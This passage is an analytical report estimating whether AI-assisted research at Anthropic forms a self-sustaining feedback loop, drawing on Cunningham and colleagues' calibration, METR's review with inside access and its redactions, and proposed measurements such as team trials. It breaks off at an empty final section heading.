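Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful public attempt to quantify the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which comes from a regression of models' ECI scores on the logarithm of their training compute. At this value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds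 the same amount.

The remaining factor is how strongly research effort responds to capability. The product of the three factors exceeds 1 if this one exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Progress therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

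No study has measured this factor directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

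The implied loop strength is about 0.56. It would exceed 1 if any one of the three factors were only about 1.8 times as large. In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### How far the answer moves

The table changes the paper's inputs, using values that other evidence makes at least arguable:

| Change to the inputs | Loop strength |
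|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold | 0.92 |
| Efficiency grew tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Staff became 2.5 times as productive instead of 4 times | 0.37 |
| The fourfold gain took 19 points instead of 16 | 0.47 |
| Labour has half the weight in research effort | 0.28 |
| Productivity rose 1.2-fold over the first eight points and the rest came later | 0.98 |
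| Tenfold efficiency growth, and labour has half the weight | 0.59 |
| Staff 2.5 times as productive, and labour has half the weight | 0.19 |

The correction for labour's weight is the hardest to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research as a whole gains less than its staff do, because labour is only one input, but their 9 per cent figure does not adjust for this. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which works out to 4.4 per cent per point.

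The 19-point row is included because the survey and the score cover different models. The staff who reported a fourfold gain were describing Mythos Preview, but the 16-point improvement is measured up to Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview scored more than 4 points above Opus 4.7. If that index is comparable with Epoch AI's, the fourfold gain corresponds to an improvement of about 19 points.

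Tenfold efficiency growth a year passes the threshold, but it implies that growth in training compute added almost nothing to leading models' scores. If each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points, better algorithms alone would have added 15 points a year, and leading models gained only about 15 to 17 points a year in total before the latest acceleration. Kaplan's statement that outsiders have overestimated Claude's training compute makes such a small contribution from compute less far-fetched, at least for Anthropic.

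A recent surge in the usefulness of AI would also bring the loop close to the threshold, because the loop's current strength depends on what the latest models add. Anthropic staff's estimates of their speed-up rose from 2 to 4 to 12 times within a year. This may reflect such a surge, but the models were also improving quickly. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index rose by about 11 points while the staff estimate doubled. If the index then rose at twice its old pace, it gained about another 18 points by November, while the estimate tripled. In both periods the estimate grew by 6 or 7 per cent per index point, well short of 15. Different people answered different questions in the surveys, so this calculation can't rule out a surge, but it shows that a staff speed-up can grow sixfold in a year without the loop getting stronger.

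Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate the same factor, using spending. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. To reach the 9 per cent that the staff survey suggests, AI labour would have to account for about 30 to 60 per cent of research spending, and no company has published its share.

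These two routes conflict, perhaps because staff overstate their gains or because the older estimates no longer hold. Companies may also have spent far too little on AI labour, in which case its share of spending understates its contribution. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI suggests that its earlier spending was a poor guide to that contribution.

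### Which link each disclosure describes

| Disclosure | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Response of research effort to capability | How much of the work was coding, and what the next model will add |
| Staff speed-up | The same response | Labour's weight, exaggeration, and the gain from the latest model |
| Share of research that AI leads | The same response | How much the work matters and how long people would have taken |
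| Statements in system cards | The same response | Its size |
| Estimates of acceleration | All three factors and the growth of outside inputs | How much each contributed |

Four of the five rows concern the same factor. Companies have published much less about the return to research, although an error in estimating it changes the estimate of the loop's strength just as much.

The share of code written by AI is the most quoted figure but one of the least informative, and it depends on what a company counts. Anthropic's figure of more than 80 per cent covers code merged into production, while its leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more counting scripts and experimental code. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeats a range of 70 to 90 per cent from a report in TIME.

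A company where AI writes a high share of the code could have a strong loop or a weak one, because the share describes how much AI does now, while the loop's strength depends on how much more research the next model makes possible. Suppose AI writes 85 per cent of the code at two companies. At the first, the next model also designs better experiments, and each ECI point adds 20 per cent to research effort. At the second, the next model only writes the same code a little faster, researchers still wait for experiments to finish, and each point adds 2 per cent. With the paper's other values, the loop strengths are 1.3 and 0.13. The share of code written by AI may change little at either company, since it can't rise above 100 per cent.

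Redwood Research argued in a post that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code has little value. One reader objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge, but high-quality code can still have little value.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that work used to take 26 per cent of staff time and now takes none, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. For staff to be 4 times faster overall, AI must also make the remaining work about 3 times faster, and for them to be 12 times faster, it must make that work about 9 times faster. The figure is therefore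 little help in estimating total speed-up unless Anthropic also measures how much AI helps with the work that people still lead.

System cards mix numbers with judgements. The Mythos Preview card described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, with most of the help going to engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa shows that this can be true even if researchers have become more than twice as fast. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, researchers who work 2.8 times faster make research progress 1.8 times faster, and doubling progress requires them to work 3.5 times faster. However, with the same weights, the fourfold gain that staff reported in the survey would make progress 2.1 times faster, which is more than a doubling. For the card's judgement to be right, either the staff overestimated their gain or labour's true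 weight is below one half.

Benchmark results in the model cards are also hard to convert into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. Nobody knows how to compare these two results in terms of research effort.

Estimates of acceleration come closest to measuring the whole loop, but what they measure depends on how acceleration is defined. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and growth in compute doesn't count towards it. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while the staff speed-up reached 3.5 times, research would be going about five times as fast when the company reached its threshold. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had not yet doubled its progress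 even though its models were improving several times faster than before.

### Two firms with the same published figures

Consider two invented firms, A and B, that publish identical figures. They differ only in quantities that real companies keep to themselves:

| Quantity | Published | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Yes | 85 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Staff speed-up | Yes | 4 times | 4 times |
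| Gain in capability index | Yes | 16 points a year and rising | 16 points a year and rising |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | No | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Yearly growth in training compute | No | about 4-fold | about 2-fold |
| Yearly growth in research effort before AI helped | No | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Staff speed-up eight index points ago | No | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Labour's weight in research effort | No | 0.4 | 0.7 |
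| **Loop strength** | No | **0.2** | **1.1** |

Firms A and B improve at the same pace because A's faster growth in training compute makes up for its slower algorithmic progress. If each firm's algorithmic efficiency grew at its current yearly rate before AI helped, returns to research are 1 for A and 1.6 for B. Staff at both firms now report the same speed-up, but B's came almost entirely from its latest models. A further index point makes A's researchers about 9 per cent faster and B's about 15 per cent faster. After adjusting for labour's weight in research effort, that point adds 3.5 per cent to A's effort and 10.5 per cent to B's.

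A and B accelerate equally, but for different reasons. A must expand its research staff and experiment compute about 4.5-fold a year to match B's acceleration. B has stopped expanding both, and AI supplies all the growth in its research effort.

If both firms then froze their staff and every kind of compute, A's rate of algorithmic progress would fall by almost half within a year, while B's would rise by about 15 per cent and keep rising. This assumes the Jones law with λ = 1 and no change in the three factors. An outsider could not have told from the published figures which firm would slow down and which would speed up.

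The loop's strength is unidentified in the statistical sense, meaning that more than one value fits the data. Surveying more staff or counting the code more carefully would not help, because the missing information concerns other quantities. B is also not an extreme case, since replacing just one of its values for the return to research, labour's weight or the timing of the speed-up with A's would lower its strength to between 0.6 and 0.7.

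METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli attributes less than half to it, because they treat the company's unpublished experiment compute differently.

Toner and colleagues found a similar problem at their workshop, where participants had four pictures of automation in mind. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the research and its contribution compounds. In the second, AI takes over just as much, but its discoveries are too small to keep capabilities growing. In the third, progress is held back by the tasks AI can't do. In the fourth, which the report calls the "expanding pie", people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work from them. A rising share of AI-led research is consistent with the early years of all four.

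Toner and colleagues add that sceptics and people who expect fast progress can both explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could attribute this to a limit in the models' general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could attribute it to poor software tools that would soon be fixed.

### Why companies publish what they do

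Companies have a good commercial reason to publish the less informative figures. Rivals learn little from a staff survey, but from a record of algorithmic efficiency and experiment compute they would learn what works and how much to spend on it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The secrecy may be justified, but it most affects the data needed to estimate the return to research.

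Anthropic and OpenAI have a marketing reason to publish large numbers, because they sell coding tools and can advertise them by showing that their own engineers hardly write code any more. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever and that its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid acceleration also supports the argument for slowing down.

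Companies also have incentives to report small numbers. A company that reports crossing a risk threshold invites regulation and may have to take costly precautions under its own policy. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this claim was less certain in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

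According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the registration document for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors could read this as a boast about the technology or as the kind of warning that lawyers add to limit liability. Outsiders therefore can't correct company figures by always lowering them.

Honestly reported measures can also change in meaning, because AI changes the work they describe. A contributor to a discussion at Redwood Research argues that, for this reason, the speed-up on current work and the fraction of work AI does are both nearly useless as measures.

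Two of Anthropic's figures could either overstate or understate improvement. Its average for code per person includes anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. That average falls if sales staff start making small changes with Claude's help, even though nobody has become less productive, and rises if occasional contributors stop writing code. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges success in these sessions, and staff choose which problems to hand over. The success rate understates the improvement if staff give harder problems to better models, and overstates it if they learn to avoid requests that fail.

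### The case that public evidence was enough

Mowshowitz thinks people have used this uncertainty as an excuse to ignore the obvious. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, he was mainly surprised that others were surprised. Employees with access to the private data had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and a later card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models reported about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

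Mowshowitz has a strong case on the pace of progress. More cautious outsiders had expected much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. People who dismissed the companies' statements as hype ended up further from METR's estimate than people who took them roughly at face value. Mowshowitz concedes that a chart of public models alone could also be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

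Mowshowitz's argument is a weaker guide to the loop's strength, because it concerns how fast models improve and how much of the work AI does. If steady feedback accounted for the whole speed-up, a pace 1.15 times the old one would imply a strength of 0.13, a pace 1.5 times as fast would imply 0.33, and a doubling would imply 0.5. Mowshowitz could therefore be right about the pace even if the loop is well below the threshold. Todd's extrapolation doesn't settle the question either, because even a fully automated company needs a high enough return to research to keep accelerating.

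The public record indicates that AI contributes far more to research than it did in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues are surely right that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. It is less clear whether each new point of capability still adds more than the last, given the steady 6 or 7 per cent in Anthropic's staff estimates. Most plausible combinations of the inputs give a strength between 0.2 and 0.9, so the loop is probably below the threshold in 2026. That conclusion would be wrong if the return to research were near 2 and labour had most of the weight.

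## What an outside evaluator found with inside access

Between August and October 2026, METR examined some of Anthropic's non-public records. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR published this assessment on 5 November, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence. Outsiders now have a better-informed estimate but still cannot repeat the reasoning behind it.

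### What METR could see

The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Records like these could help distinguish a company that relies on buying more chips from one that relies on its own AI, even if both publish the same figures.

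Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. That date matters more to the self-improvement loop than the public release date, because a model can help with research months before it is released, or even if it is never released.

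Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called this arrangement "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions.

An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. In the November assessment, METR saw far more but could publish much less of what it saw, though it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

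METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. That pressure is harder to remove than one person's conflict of interest, because an evaluator needs access to do this kind of work.

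Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Although separate from the acceleration estimate, the check might have helped show how many chips the company devotes to improving its models, which is one of the hardest inputs for outsiders to estimate.

### How much faster the models improve

METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. It compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team thought the new pace was about twice the old one, but METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

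The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, AECI. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. METR and others have analysed the scores in several ways:

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in METR's analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
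| A jump with the first Mythos model, then a steeper line | 1.63 |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The second row shows the effect of changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent. This is a small improvement if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the ones it could already do, but a large one if they are much harder. The same test results can therefore produce different slopes. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

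METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing them with rivals' models could hide some of its progress. The public data do not show which explanation is right.

Unreleased models are the most useful addition to the benchmark evidence. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once in April and then returned to its old slope.

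dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old slope, still fits the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within about 1.7 points of them, or three weeks of progress at the new rate. If these are versions of the same underlying model, as dprkay suspects, the chart contains fewer independent observations than it appears to. The evidence for some acceleration is good, but the case for a full doubling depends heavily on what METR saw and could not publish.

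### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not of the whole pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI's help, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues reach the same figure from METR's estimates.

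Anthropic's employees disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A pace that depends on hiring will slow when the company stops expanding its staff.

The twelvefold labour speed-up that staff report does little to settle this. It comes from informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made their work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra, who was not on the project, independently infers a roughly tenfold speed-up from the doubled pace, but she assumes that AI caused a large share of the acceleration.

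METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. For now, the acceleration comes mainly from people using AI.

METR gave several reasons its estimate could be wrong. The true acceleration could be higher if AI is closer to automating research than it appears. It could be lower if other factors contributed more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic had been improving unusually slowly before October 2025. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models getting most of the tasks right. METR also does not know how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

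Some of these errors would change only the size of the acceleration, and others only AI's share of it. For example, an unusually slow earlier period would exaggerate the acceleration even if AI had caused all of it. If Anthropic had greatly expanded its experiment compute, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling could be real but AI's direct share much smaller. One advantage METR has over a company assessing itself is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration and so did not set out to confirm it.

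### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed the missing material in general terms, and Bot Mutiny describes it as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

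Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

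The secrecy may also keep the wider industry from speeding up, but it prevents readers from checking the 80 per cent figure. To do that, they would need to know how quickly Anthropic's algorithms, research staff and experiment compute had grown, and how much AI labour the company used. If more staff and chips alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its old level instead of 1.2, AI would account for only 40 per cent of the increase, but the AECI chart would look the same.

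Readers also cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. They do not know whether METR examined the supply of chips for experiments, the length of training runs or the difficulty of finding new ideas. They also do not know how large a bottleneck would have to be to count. Even a complete analysis could miss a shortage of compute that appears only later, as AI labour grows.

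Publishing everything would not necessarily have ended the disagreement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. But publication would have let other analysts argue for different interpretations, as dprkay did with the chart.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the benefit of access most clearly, because METR read both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

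In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below the threshold of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR worked out that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before by one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

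The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the 186-page document moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst of it. Anthropic left out how close it was to its threshold, though it did not hide a known breach.

In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

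METR's disagreement in the autumn, over how Anthropic had described a number, was more specific than what it had been able to express about the February report. At the time of that report, METR (2026) had some non-public material but little direct evidence about the pace of research. It wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. The main dispute in the spring was whether a survey of 16 people could support that conclusion.

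### The company's twofold threshold

The factor of 2 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". First, Anthropic sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup can plausibly be attributed to AI automating research, rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

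A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate supports her view if the second condition requires only that AI plausibly caused most of the doubling. If AI has to produce a doubling by itself, the company falls slightly short, because METR estimates that AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8.

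The choice of baseline could also change the answer. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's. But AI was already giving researchers some help during 2025, so METR's baseline may include some of AI's effect, which would make its ratio too low. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the first condition before the doubling appeared in any benchmark.

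On a plain reading, Anthropic has probably met the threshold, and "may imminently" is a cautious description. A steady self-improvement loop with a strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, so meeting the threshold would not mean that Anthropic's loop had become self-sustaining.

### What a doubled pace implies for the loop

If feedback has had time to take full effect, the loop's strength equals the share of the current pace that comes from AI. By METR's central estimates, AI contributes 0.8 of a pace of 2, so the strength would be 0.4. But the loop may be stronger than that, because AI's help may have become substantial only recently. Feedback builds up over time, so reaching the same pace in a few months takes a stronger loop than reaching it over several years.

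The table shows how much this matters. It attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI throughout and uses the Jones law with λ and β equal to 1. It also assumes that research effort would grow threefold a year without AI, and that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress.

| New pace as a multiple of the old | Strength if feedback has taken full effect | If feedback began a year ago | If it began six months ago |
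|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Only the most extreme combination passes the threshold. The last two columns also depend on the assumption that AI's help grew smoothly from nothing. If part of that help came from a sudden improvement in tools, some of the present speed would be a one-off gain that is already fading. A weaker loop could then have produced the same pace, and its strength could be below even the value in the first column.

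METR's analysis cannot distinguish these cases because it fits a single straight line to the models since October 2025, which cannot show whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. These figures are weak evidence that the pace is still increasing, because the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is far wider than the whole rise.

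Forecasters have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions from the assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They all now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will have AI researchers that it would rather keep than the best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's finding that AI's help is already large makes such forecasts more credible, but it does not establish that the acceleration will compound. That depends on the return to research and on the bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted.

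The finding fits the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues reasonably well. At their central value for the loop's strength, 0.56, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without AI. With labour given half the weight in research effort, the strength falls to 0.28 and the speed-up to 1.4. METR's implied speed-up of 1.7 is between the two, which gives anyone who had accepted the lower value some reason to raise it.

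The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both estimates depend on reports from Anthropic's employees and on closely related capability indices. The agreement also depends on AI accounting for 80 per cent of the doubling, which cannot be verified. If the share is only 40 per cent, the strength of a loop that has taken full effect falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the corrected calibration would be slightly too high instead of too low.

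## Measurements that would determine the loop's strength

AI companies already hold most of the records needed to measure the return to research, one of the three factors in the loop's strength. Another factor, how much research effort responds to capability, is harder to measure and requires experiments, because no record shows what a team would have achieved with a different model.

### Records that companies already keep

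Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like AI companies to share. The table gives the five requests most relevant to the loop's strength. Its sensitivity ratings draw on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which assesses 14 possible measures of AI's role in AI research.

| Record | Factor it would narrow | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Return to research | High |
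| Research spending by input, over time | Return to research, and labour's weight | Moderate for compute's share of the total, higher for details |
| Inference compute used for research | Response of research effort to capability, and return to research | High |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Return to research | Moderate to high |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | Response of research effort to capability | Probably low, since companies already publish similar shares |

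Measurements of training compute would help most in estimating the return to research (r). If research effort triples every year, public estimates of efficiency growth allow values of r from 1 to 2.1. Company records that narrowed this growth to between fourfold and sixfold a year would put r between 1.3 and 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for efficiency estimates from training runs of several sizes, which would test their assumption that a better algorithm raises capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

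Staff records would make a smaller difference. Suppose a company's total staff and experiment compute both tripled in a year, but its research staff only doubled. With labour weighted at 0.41, research effort grew about 2.5-fold, rather than the threefold implied by total staff. If efficiency tripled, r was 1.18 rather than 1. A company unwilling to publish each input could publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays for inputs. If spending rose 3.6-fold while prices fell by 10 per cent, effort grew fourfold.

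Data on the inference compute used in research would help to show AI labour's share of research spending. Keeping the other values in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the loop's strength would be between 0.3 and 0.6 if that share were 30 per cent, and between 0.5 and 1 if it were half. These estimates are reliable only if managers have judged the value of AI labour correctly.

The share of technical advances that AI produces is useful only if a company reports it for successive models. Suppose AI produces 20 per cent of the advances with one model and 30 per cent with a model two ECI points better, while people produce as many as before. Total output then rises by 14 per cent, or about 7 per cent per point, which implies a loop strength of 0.43 in the same calibration. A simple count would treat minor fixes and major discoveries alike, so the company should weight each advance by the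 compute it saves.

### Other useful indicators

Only some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would help determine the loop's strength, since many concern human oversight. The most useful is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, for both training and running a model. Reporting both would test the assumption, made in simple models of the loop, that they fall together.

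Software that records how researchers spend their time would show how much of the work AI has sped up and how much now goes into checking its output. It would miss thinking away from the computer, and it raises privacy problems. A breakdown of compute by use would show whether a company is running more AI for its own research or only to serve more customers. Compute's share of research spending is easier to report but ambiguous, because it also rises when a company does larger training runs or chip prices go up.

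Toner and colleagues consider companies' internal measurements of the pace of algorithmic progress, and their researchers' own impressions, both easy to collect and especially valuable. They also suggest comparing how much compute is used for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people. This would show how much managers trust AI's research judgement, but not whether that trust is justified.

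None of these indicators measures what fraction of AI's work reaches the next model. Burtsev lists this fraction as a quantity to measure, along with the length of the development cycle and the transfer of improvements between firms. A company could estimate the fraction by following a random sample of AI-proposed changes through testing and into the final training recipe.

Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures reveal automation only after it has happened. Automating the last bottleneck task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures.

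### Withholding AI from research teams

A company could randomly choose some research teams to work without AI for a few months and compare their progress with the other teams' progress. The comparison would show how much AI currently contributes, without relying on staff estimates. Chan and colleagues suggest also testing AI working alone, which would show how much people still add.

But one such trial can't determine the loop's strength. Suppose teams with AI make 1.8 times as much progress as teams without it. If the figure was 1.75 with the previous model, which scored two ECI points lower, the calibration gives a loop strength of about 0.1. If it was 1.5, the strength is about 0.6. The company would therefore have to repeat the trial with each new model.

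The result could understate AI's contribution, because teams without AI would still benefit from code and ideas that other teams produced with it. It could also overstate that contribution, because the teams without AI would have lost tools they had organised their work around. Researchers might refuse to take part or save certain projects for later, as happened in METR's trial with programmers.

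### Giving teams different models

Comparing two models avoids taking AI away from anyone, and it measures the missing factor more directly. Suppose a company randomly gives half its teams a new model and leaves the rest with the old one, which scores three ECI points lower. All teams start from the same code, with equal staff and experiment compute. After two months, the changes found by an average team with the old model improve efficiency by 6 per cent, against 7.5 per cent with the new one. The new model has made progress 1.25 times as fast, so

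response of research effort = ln(1.25) / 3 = 0.074 per ECI point

With a return to research of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the loop strength is 1 × 0.074 × 6.5, or 0.48. To reach the threshold, teams with the new model would have had to make 1.59 times as much progress.

This calculation treats progress as a direct measure of research effort, which is correct only if λ in the Jones law is 1. If λ is 0.5, making progress 25 per cent faster takes 56 per cent more effort. The response then doubles to 0.15 and the loop strength to 0.97, even though the experimental results are the same.

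Chance differences between teams would also make the measured ratio less certain. If results typically vary by a factor of two between teams using the same model, the trial would need about 150 teams for a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 1.56 around the ratio of 1.25. If λ is 1, that interval would rule out a self-sustaining loop but would not establish that the new model helped. The company would need fewer teams if each one switched between the models, because it could then compare each team's results under the two models.

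A larger gap between the models would make the effect easier to detect, but the result would average over older models and could hide a recent strengthening of the loop. The trial could also miss benefits that appear only after researchers learn to use the new model. If several teams found the same improvement, adding up their results would overstate the company's gain.

### Changing the compute budget

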